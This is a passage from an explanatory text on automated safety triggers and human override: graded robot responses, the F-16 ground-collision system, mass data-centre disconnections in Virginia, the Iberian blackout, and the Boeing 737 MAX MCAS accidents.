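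The cost rule for a single trigger extends to several actions. Suppose a robot arm may be about to strike a person, and that a strike does 1,000 units of harm. A warning costs 1 unit in lost attention and prevents a fifth of strikes, because some people step back. Slowing the arm costs 10 units and prevents three fifths. Stopping it costs 100 and prevents them all. The machine pays these costs whether or not anyone is there. If p is the probability that someone is, the expected total is 1,000p for doing nothing, 1 + 800p for warning, 10 + 400p for slowing and 100 for stopping. Choosing the cheapest gives:

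| Probability that a person is there | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Carry on |
| 0.5% to 2.25% | Warn |
| 2.25% to 22.5% | Slow down |
| Above 22.5% | Stop |

If the machine could only carry on or stop, it should stop at any probability above 10%. With the intermediate steps, it starts responding at 0.5%, but its threshold for stopping rises to more than 20%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an action that causes little disruption prevents much of the harm.

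An intermediate action isn't worth including if it achieves little. If slowing prevents only a tenth of strikes, for example, it is never the best choice, and the arm should go straight from warning to stopping at about 12%. Waymo's cars faced a similar problem at deep water, where driving in slowly may be little better than driving in fast. In its construction-zone update, the company added an intermediate step by making cars slow down when they detect that they may be in such a zone. Slowing is more useful in a closed lane because it gives workers more time to get clear and remote staff more time to intervene.

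A graded response also needs time for each step. A designer can gain time by starting the mildest steps early, since a false warning or a brief reduction in speed does little harm. The Uber car could have slowed down when it first detected an object it could not identify. At 30 mph instead of 43, it would have needed about 13 metres to stop, which it would still have had with 1.2 seconds left.

Poor evidence is also a strong reason to choose an action that someone can reverse. Staying still or moving slowly usually leaves more options open than driving off, dropping a load or releasing a chemical, which may leave none. But stopping is not always reversible. Cutting the power to a balancing robot makes it fall, and a data centre that disconnects from the grid may stay disconnected until someone resets it. The designer has to work out which options each action rules out for that particular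 machine.

Delay is useful for a similar reason, since evidence usually improves as an event approaches. The best time for a drastic action is often the last moment at which it will still work, because acting earlier means intervening in many situations that would have resolved themselves. The machine therefore has to calculate when that moment is.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

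The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, makes this calculation continuously. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began fitting it to operational F-16s in 2014, after decades of research with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or become disoriented and dive without realising it. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the system needed the authority to fly the aircraft.

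Its designers ranked three requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions, which is its purpose. This order settles conflicts that the designers could not foresee individually. If the navigation data are unreliable, for example, a sudden pull-up could endanger the aircraft, so the first requirement favours staying inactive. The designers accepted some missed activations to prevent harmful false ones. Waymo's school-bus fault occurred because two rules conflicted and their order was wrong for that situation.

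The system compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled until its wings were level and then pulled up at about 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It acts only when that recovery path is about to come within a set margin of the terrain.

A simple altitude limit would not work, because the height needed for a recovery varies so much. In a pull-up, the aircraft follows roughly a circular arc. If its speed is v and the acceleration bending its path is a, the radius of the arc is v²/a, and an aircraft diving at an angle θ loses this much height before it levels out:

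height lost = (v²/a) × (1 − cos θ)

Gravity offsets about 1 g of a 5 g pull-up, leaving about 4 g to curve the flight path. At 300 metres per second, or about 580 knots, the aircraft needs about 820 metres of height to recover from a 50-degree dive but only 140 from a 20-degree dive. At half that speed, the 50-degree dive needs about 205 metres. Rolling upright first uses more height, about 230 metres for each second in the fast, steep dive. A fixed limit of 820 metres would take control more than six seconds too soon in the 20-degree dive, while a limit of 140 metres would act too late to recover from the steep one.

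Acting at the last moment also met the second requirement. Fighter pilots often dive at targets and fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. In flight tests, pilots generally did not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began within about a second and a half of the last possible moment. By then, a pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already, so the lack of a response is evidence that the pilot needs help. Before the system acts, the display warns the pilot with two arrowheads that move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins.

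In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 rolled into a steep dive and passed the speed of sound while his instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up below 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count assumes that each pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easy to accept for an unconscious pilot but less certain for a disoriented one.

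Published accounts describe nuisance activations as rare, but they are much less precise about them than about prevented crashes. Nuisance activations leave less evidence, and some pilots may not report them. The ratio of useful to unwanted activations is therefore uncertain, but a brief, unnecessary climb usually does little harm compared with a pilot's death.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a robotaxi. Mountains don't move, so a map can show where they are, and climbing away from the ground is nearly always safe. No single manoeuvre would have been right for the Cruise car after every collision, and its maps could not show where the pedestrian was.

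## Many machines obeying the same rule at once

In *common-mode activation*, one event triggers many machines that follow the same rule. A dip in a region's supply voltage reaches every data centre there almost at once, so sites that respond to dips in the same way will all act together. A power cut in San Francisco similarly stalled many robotaxis at the same time. By contrast, an unwanted pull-up by the Air Force's ground-collision system affects one aircraft, because F-16s meet different terrain at different times.

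Suppose 100 data centres each draw 30 megawatts (MW) and switch to their own generators on 1% of days. If they switch independently, an average of one site a day leaves the grid, and ten or more leave on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If the same events trigger every site, all 100 leave together on three or four days a year, and the grid loses 3,000 MW of demand each time. Each site's records look the same in both cases, so even thorough testing of a trigger at one site doesn't show the owner how it will affect the grid.

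The grid is vulnerable because generation and consumption have to match from second to second. If a large load disappears, the generators briefly produce more than users draw, which raises the frequency of the supply. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts voltage surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second and then reconnected it automatically. Utilities use this *automatic reclosing* because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves. If the fault remains, each reconnection makes the voltage dip again across the surrounding area, and the equipment leaves the line disconnected after a set number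 of attempts.

This line had three reclosing attempts. The two ends reconnected together on the first attempt and separately on the other two, so the original fault and the reclosing produced six voltage dips. The timings come from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops the mandatory reliability standards for the US grid.

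| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | First end, second attempt |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Other end, second attempt |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | First end, third attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Other end, third attempt |

The dips took the nearby voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total, and the line's protection cleared each one correctly.

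Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly when the voltage drops. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also had logic that counted dips and, typically after three within a minute, moved the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total reduction was about 1,500 MW, all of it data-centre load, and utility equipment disconnected none of it.

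The signal was the supply voltage, which the sites measured correctly. The condition was three dips in a minute, the action was to move to backup power, and the release was a latch that only a person could reset. Each choice is easy to defend from the owner's side, because repeated dips can mean the supply is about to fail, the batteries can carry a site only briefly, and a latch stops the site from switching back and forth.

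However, the condition was a poor proxy for a failing supply. The logic counted the three dips as separate signs of failure, when all three came from one fault on a line that the utility was about to leave out of service. A threshold of five dips in a minute would not have been reached, because no minute contained more than four. The original threshold would not have been reached either if the utility had left just over a minute between its first two attempts, as it did between the last two.

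Diesel rotary systems also kept some load off the grid. In these systems, a heavy flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and someone typically has to return the load to the grid by hand. A single dip at these sites can therefore have the same effect as three dips at a site with a counter.

The frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is heavy. NERC concluded that the event caused no significant operating problems, but it was concerned that operators had not anticipated the loss and that the next one could be larger.

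The cost rule explains why owners set such triggers to act on weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary transfer costs a site $1,000 and an interruption to its servers costs $10 million. The site should then transfer whenever the chance of an interruption exceeds about 0.01%. If the transfer, made at the same moment as its neighbours', also adds $1 million of risk for everyone else on the grid, counting that risk raises the threshold to about 9%. Site owners don't pay for the added risk, so they have little reason to include it when choosing a setting.

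### The larger event of July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure caused another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia to disconnect automatically. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, and a further 1,099 MW of load disconnected in response.

Those two figures add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total load fell by only about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Some sites may have returned before the second group left, or demand elsewhere may have risen. The event was still the largest of its kind that PJM had recorded, more than twice the size of either the 2024 event or another of about 1,500 MW in February 2025. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

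The second wave is more worrying than the size of the first. In 2026, some sites triggered others, whereas in the 2024 event an outside fault was enough to trigger every site. The second wave was 37% as large as the first. If each later wave had also been 37% as large as the one before, the losses would have levelled off at about 4,700 MW. If each wave had been as large as the one before, sites would have kept disconnecting until something else brought the voltage down. The actual proportion depends on how many sites have thresholds just above the voltage already reached, so it can differ greatly from one day to the next.

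In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but by November, when it was seeking approval for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote that the scale and speed of such transfers had "posed serious threats". Both statements can be true, because a grid can come through an event safely and still have been at risk, but PJM had a reason to stress the danger in November. It already serves about 10 gigawatts (GW) of load from large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If one fault moved the same share of 40 GW, about 15 GW would leave the grid, though that is probably too high for a single fault because the new sites won't all be near the same line.

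### Too sensitive, or never coordinated

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, blamed the sites' settings. He said the 2026 fault had cleared normally and that data centres, which he called "too sensitive", should not disconnect for such a fault. PJM had seen the problem before with wind and solar plants, whose inverters (the electronics that connect them to the grid) also disconnected during minor disturbances. In 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants.

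Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, disagrees in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He argues that nobody had coordinated the two protection schemes involved in the 2024 event, the line's reclosing and the data centres' counters. In his view "no individual setting was wrong". Owners chose cautious thresholds because "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything", and then copied the designs from campus to campus.

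NERC's timings support Savalia's account of 2024. Most of the load stayed connected through the first two dips and disconnected at the third, which was shorter than the second. A counter can explain this pattern, which sensitivity to a single dip cannot. Bernabeu was speaking about 2026, when the first 2,970 MW disconnected as the line failed, according to a preliminary account from the utility Dominion. If one dip was enough, those sites were too sensitive even by the standard of the 2024 counters. Dominion has not said how many dips occurred or which settings responded, so a counter may also have contributed in 2026.

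Each explanation also suits the interests of the organisation it comes from. If the sites are too sensitive, their owners must change their settings. If nobody coordinated the two schemes, utilities share the work of fixing the problem, and Savalia asks them to tell data centres how their lines reclose. He writes in a personal capacity, but his employer would bear some of the cost of new rules. He accepts that cost and recommends abandoning counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours.

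### New rules for large computing loads

NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026. According to Savalia, NERC asked grid planners to collect the settings of data centres' power supplies, models of their protective devices, the voltage and timing at which the centres reconnect, and how quickly their load can rise and fall. Responses were due on 3 August. Without this information, a planner is unlikely to foresee that the third voltage dip on a line will disconnect a gigawatt of demand.

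On 16 July, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made part of NERC's programme compulsory because it wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could provide. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to file its first standards for these loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the rest by 1 March 2027. But the first standards will not specify how severe a disturbance a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. A PJM engineer said in August that NERC was expected to set those requirements in 2027.

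Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's draft standards passed their final ballot in October. The standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, whereas NERC's earlier draft criteria for registering such sites started at 20 MW and 60 kV. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

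PJM's proposal, filed on 16 November, does include requirements to stay connected. PJM asked for them to take effect on 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, already has such rules, but they exempt many sites that were operating, or had a signed connection agreement, before mid-November 2025. Such an exemption leaves in place the kind of equipment that caused the Virginia events. A one-year deadline may be too short for some sites, since Savalia says that some existing sites lack the capability and that some design changes take several years.

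### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, cascading disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes the blackout in *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years. The association set up an expert panel, whose final report appeared in March 2026.

The machines that disconnected were mostly power plants, which had triggers that took them off the grid when the voltage was too high, to protect their equipment. The first plants tripped at 12:32. More than 700 MW of solar generation then disconnected in the Badajoz region, followed within two seconds by nearly 1,000 MW more across five provinces, according to a summary of the report in the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. The collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoring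 supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The voltage rose in Virginia because consumers disconnected, whereas in Spain it rose as generators disconnected, partly because of *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, so the voltage rises when the plant disconnects. The higher voltage then trips other plants, which raises the voltage further.

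The panel found several faults in the triggers. Some thresholds were too low, at voltages where the rules required plants to stay connected, POWER Magazine reports. Some plants tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Others measured voltage away from their grid connection, at points where it could be higher. At least ten trips broke the applicable requirements.

Even correct settings might not have kept every plant connected. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, while most European networks stay between 380 and 420 kV, but it required generators to remain connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left too little margin between normal operation and disconnection, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The voltage passed 435 kV during the collapse, so some plants could have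 disconnected while following the rules exactly.

ENTSO-E lists the disconnections as one of many causes, along with oscillations (repeated swings in the flow of power), weak voltage control and differences in how plants regulated voltage. Most renewable plants had to keep a fixed ratio of useful to reactive power, so they did not adjust to hold the voltage steady. Several conventional power stations that were supposed to adjust did not supply the expected reactive power. Operators also switched some voltage-control equipment by hand, which was slow.

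The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) puts even more weight on voltage control in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI notes that Spanish plants and customers had often disconnected because of high voltage before, and treats such disconnections during steady operation as symptoms of a wider problem. It counts more than 100 manual switching operations affecting voltage that morning. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the work and supplied much of the data, and both had an interest in how investigators divided responsibility between power stations and the grid operator. EPRI also worked from the panel's factual report of October 2025, which preceded the final one. Still, the panel and EPRI agree that voltage control was poor. Better triggers would not have corrected that, but they would have given operators more time and perhaps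 kept enough plants connected to stop the cascade.

EPRI describes another way one trigger can act on many machines. Many Spanish renewable plants connect to the main grid through substations that other companies own. When protection equipment disconnected one of these substations, every plant behind it also lost its connection to the grid, whatever the plant's own settings.

Rooftop and other solar installations below 1 MW added to the cascade by disconnecting in large numbers, and local network operators could not see their output in real time. Data centres below the 50 MW limit in the American proposals could do the same. Twenty-five sites of 40 MW add up to 1,000 MW, and if they share a design, a single fault can disconnect them all, even though the proposed rules would cover none of them.

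### Staying connected and coming back

Under a *ride-through requirement*, a machine must stay connected during disturbances of up to a stated depth and length. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes the version PJM was proposing in September. A data centre may reduce its consumption in proportion to the drop in voltage during a moderate dip, and by as much as it needs to during a deep one. In both cases, it must return to more than 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

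Under this rule, servers can run briefly on batteries during the dip, as many already do, provided that the site then returns to the grid. The manual latch would break the rule, as would the diesel rotary systems if someone still had to reconnect them by hand.

The number of voltage dips a requirement covers matters as much as their depth. Dominion asks sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which closely matches the 2024 event. AEP, another utility in PJM's region, asks for at least two consecutive disturbances. A site that disconnects at the third dip would meet AEP's minimum but not Dominion's.

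Staggering the settings can also make sites that do have to leave the grid go at different times. Suppose the 1,260 MW in Virginia had belonged to four equal groups, with counters set at three, four, five and six dips a minute. In the 2024 sequence, 315 MW would have left at the third dip and another 315 MW at the fourth, five seconds later, while the other half would have stayed. Savalia recommends a related practice, grading the settings against the utility's reclosing sequence, but neither Virginia event tested it.

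Staggering the thresholds works less well if disconnections raise the voltage. Each group that disconnects can then push the next one over its threshold, so a range of thresholds only turns one large loss into a series of smaller ones. Staggering the delays is more useful, because automatic equipment can lower the voltage before the next group acts. The delays have to be long enough for that equipment to work but short enough to protect the machines inside the site.

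The utility can also adjust its automatic reclosing. NERC advises grid companies configuring this feature to consider how much load might disconnect. A longer gap between attempts would keep a three-in-a-minute counter from triggering, but it would also leave a healthy line out of service for longer after a temporary fault. This is a weak defence on its own, because a counter with a longer window would need a longer gap, and the utility may not know which counters its customers have.

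Coordinated testing can reveal such mismatches. Savalia mentions commissioning tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers are running. These tests would probably not have exposed the 2024 problem, because a 10% change stays within the range where PJM expects normal operation. A better test would replay the six recorded dips at their actual depths and intervals and check whether the site recovers without help. Planners would still have to combine the results in a model of the whole region, because the second wave of 2026 began with a rise in voltage that no single site could have produced.

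When planners doubt a site's settings, ERCOT tells them to assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not reconnect during the simulation. Every dip in the 2024 event was deeper and longer than that. The assumption applies until the site documents what it can do. This gives owners a reason to share their settings, because a site that can show it stays connected will look less dangerous in the planner's study.

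Reconnection needs its own rule, because a shared trigger can also bring many machines back at once. If every data centre reconnected as soon as the voltage had been normal for ten minutes, thousands of megawatts of load would return together. Henry's *Large Load Risk* says that a draft NERC white paper recommends ERCOT's rules as the baseline for national ones, and that those rules also cover the return to normal operation, which must not be too rapid.

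The right speed for reconnecting load depends on how long it has been disconnected. After a dip of a twentieth of a second, generators are still producing power for the disconnected sites, so a return within two seconds restores the balance. After ten minutes, operators have reduced generation and need time to raise it again. Spreading the return of 3,800 MW evenly over an hour would add about 63 MW a minute. NERC wants agreements with large customers to set such a rate, and as of September, PJM planned to develop its own limits in the first quarter of 2027.

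## Who prevails when person and machine disagree

Grid operators can correct a sudden loss of load without the data centres counteracting the correction, but a pilot whose aircraft keeps lowering its nose has to overpower the automation or disable it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the crews could not do either for long enough.

### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX is a version of the long-established Boeing 737 with larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, for example near a stall or in a tight turn, these engines tended to push the nose up. They also made the control column feel lighter than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows. Boeing addressed this with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). FAA (2020) describes its purpose as restoring the required feel in conditions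 where airliners do not normally fly.

MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally tilt it to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. Because they are much smaller than the stabiliser, a badly trimmed stabiliser can push the nose down harder than the elevators can raise it.

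According to the NTSB's 2019 recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS activated when the pilots were flying manually, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and one angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare them, so false readings from one sensor could keep the cycle going.

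According to the FAA, MCAS reset when the pilot released the trim switch, however brief the correction had been, so each correction allowed it to activate again. Each activation moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of how far out of trim it already was. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin) puts this amount at 2.5 degrees at low speed. An earlier version, which acted only at high speed and high g-force, moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees.

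The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately, so the movements could add up. A pilot who reversed 80% of every movement would leave half a degree uncorrected each time. After five activations, the stabiliser would be as far out of trim as if the pilot had left one activation wholly uncorrected.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS and rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the equipment would be.

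That rating depended on the crew responding promptly. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column growing heavier, and would immediately trim against the movement. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a *runaway stabiliser*, a known fault, and follow a memorised procedure that ends with disconnecting the trim motor with two cutout switches and trimming by hand. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

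Pilots tested the response in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser and did not reproduce the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On both accident flights, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect the pilots' response. MCAS also stopped after some seconds and then started again, unlike a continuous runaway.

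There had been signs that a slow response could be fatal. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) discusses a ten-second test scenario involving a Boeing test pilot, the result of which was classed as catastrophic.

### Lion Air flight 610

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX was flying with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repairer had miscalibrated to read about 20 degrees too high. On the flight before the accident, the stick shaker operated from take-off to landing, and MCAS began lowering the nose once the flaps were up. After correcting it several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He then switched the motor back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing,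 he told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light.

A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta on 29 October with the same sensor error. They corrected the first two activations and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but the last few only partly. Curran and colleagues count 21 recoveries by the captain before he handed control to the first officer. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS was still moving the stabiliser near the end, so the crew had evidently not switched off the stabiliser motor.

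### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to move the stabiliser switches to cutout and leave them there. A Boeing bulletin gave similar instructions and warned that the stabiliser could reach its nose-down limit unless pilots completely counteracted its movements and moved both switches to cutout. Pilots had to counteract the movements completely because the switches only stop the stabiliser where it is.

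The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use them. According to SKYbrary's summary of the investigation, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, 59 degrees more than the right sensor's, and the captain's stick shaker started. The false reading also prevented the automatic throttle from reducing take-off thrust, and the crew did not reduce it themselves.

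With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. A lower number means more nose-down trim. The captain corrected briefly, but five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again and moved the stabiliser to 0.4. He then trimmed for longer and brought it back to 2.3. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, since MCAS's third command did not move the stabiliser.

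The cutout switches had disconnected MCAS, but the trim was still at half its original value, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their columns to hold the nose up. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel, against the resistance of the air flowing over the tail. That resistance grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. Over the next two and a half minutes, the speed rose from about 305 knots to above the maximum operating speed of 340, and this alone increased the resistance by about a quarter. Pulling on the column made the wheel even harder to turn, because the raised elevators put an extra load on the stabiliser.

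The wheel is also slow. Curran and colleagues use 18 turns per degree. If one unit of trim is one degree, the pilots needed about 41 turns to recover the missing 2.3 units. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that trimming by hand would have taken too much force and time. The FAA later had Boeing measure the forces on the wheel and found that they met its requirements up to the maximum operating speed, which flight 302 had exceeded.

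About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had switched the motor back on. The inputs raised the trim from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later, MCAS acted for a fourth time and lowered it to 1.0. Both pilots pulled back together but could not stop the dive, and all 157 people on board died.

### Whether the crew could have recovered

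Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) led the inquiry. Its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause and described the system's activation as unrecoverable. All ten contributory factors concerned the aircraft's design and the training, procedures and answers that Boeing provided.

The NTSB accepted that MCAS had started the emergency but disputed that the aircraft was unrecoverable, arguing that the procedures that existed at the time would have let the crew recover. It said the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage thrust also caused the accident, and that the airline had not prepared its crews to follow the Boeing bulletin and the FAA directive. It also wanted the final report to include its finding that a foreign object had struck and damaged the sensor.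 FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB published its comments separately when the final report did not include them.

The Ethiopian authorities had asked France's investigation agency, the BEA, for help (*Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ*, 2023). The BEA also wanted the report to cover the crew's performance. According to SKYbrary, it criticised the crew for not following the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated, and for repeatedly trying to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was operating.

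The Ethiopian investigators argued that regulators assume crews will diagnose a fault quickly and keep control, but that an unusual enough situation can overwhelm a crew. Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* reports that the Ethiopian team attributed the pilots' departures from procedure to stress.

The flight data support the NTSB on whether recovery was possible. The captain's second correction raised the trim by 1.9 units, so the electric motor was still strong enough to change it. If he had held the switch longer and then cut out the motor, the aircraft would probably have been controllable. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely, although their sensor error was smaller.

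Whether a crew could have recovered is a poor test of the design. Three crews faced this failure, and two lost the aircraft. The NTSB noted in its 2019 recommendations that none of the three had responded as Boeing assumed, and that experts generally want designs to limit the consequences of human error. The FAA likewise required that, in the redesigned aircraft, safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

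### What an override needs

At Warsaw, the A320's crew had no way to release the lock on the spoilers. The 737 MAX's pilots had four ways to oppose MCAS, all within reach, but each was incomplete:

| Control | Was it strong enough? | Did its effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Only until the stabiliser was too far out of trim | No, MCAS kept moving the stabiliser |
| Electric trim switches | Yes | No, MCAS could act again after five seconds |
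| Cutout switches | They stopped the motor but could not restore the trim | Yes, until someone switched the motor back on |
| Hand wheel | Not at flight 302's speed | Yes, with the motor cut out |

Operators also have to know that an override exists and how to use it. Boeing's training for the 737 MAX did not cover MCAS, and its manuals gave pilots no procedure for it. The Lion Air crews had to work out what was happening from the movements of the trim wheel. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the bulletin and knew about the switches, but they had to remember to restore the trim before using them.

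The cutout switches disabled MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim, which was the pilots' best tool for correcting what MCAS had done. To regain the electric trim, the crew had to turn MCAS back on too. A switch that disabled only the automatic commands would have let them use the electric trim for as long as necessary.

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, mostly reduces the need for an override. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises, and a pilot's trim input no longer resets it. It also stops moving the stabiliser before the elevators become too weak for pilots to control the aircraft with the column. A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous trim commands.

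The limit on authority is the most robust of these changes, because it works even if nobody detects the fault. Two sensors stuck at similar angles, like those on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao, could pass the comparison. MCAS might then lower the nose unnecessarily, but the pilots could raise it again by pulling back on the column.

### When the person is wrong

Pilots are sometimes wrong, so letting them override everything can be dangerous. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Its computers switched to a mode without stall protection, which gave the pilots more authority. The pilot flying repeatedly raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The NTSB compares the crew's confusion with that on the 737 MAX flights, where a stream of warnings also failed to lead the pilots to the right procedure.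 The Air Force's ground-collision system saves pilots by acting when they fail to.

Airbus and Boeing limit pilots differently. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls has *hard limits*. However far the pilot moves the sidestick, the computers will not allow more than 67 degrees of bank or, with the flaps up, more than 2.5 g. Boeing's 777 has *soft limits*. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

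A hard limit prevents a frightened pilot from stalling or breaking the aircraft, but it also rules out extreme actions that the designers did not foresee. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 mishandled a loss of engine power, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet. They recovered with a pull-up that reached about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft, and landed safely. An Airbus-style limit might have prevented the dive, but it would also have halved the force available for the recovery. It is hard to say whether a gentler pull-up would have worked.

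A hard limit can also act wrongly on bad sensor data, as happened on Qantas flight 72 and the Lufthansa A321, so the choice of limit depends on whether the pilot or the machine is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose a wrong outcome does 100 units of harm whichever side caused it, and the machine is right in 70% of disagreements. The average harm is then 30 units with a hard limit and 70 with no limit. With a soft limit, suppose pilots override the limit 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. The average harm falls to 24 units, 3 from correct pilots who give way and 21 from mistaken pilots who persist.

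With these invented figures, the soft limit is the best of the three when the machine is right in between 12.5% and 75% of disagreements. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the expected loss is 5 with the hard limit and 29 with the soft one. The soft limit helps only because pilots push harder when they are right than when they are wrong. Panic can remove that difference, because a panicking pilot may push as hard as one who has understood the problem.

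### An arbiter between pilot and software

In 2024, Curran and colleagues proposed SA-MCAS, which decides case by case whether the pilot or the software prevails. They argue that a designer should not make this choice in advance, because the original MCAS always gave priority to the software and the redesigned one always gives it to the pilot, so each fails when the side it favours is wrong. They overstate the software's priority in the original by claiming that it had no cutoff switch, when a Lion Air captain had used one the day before the accident.

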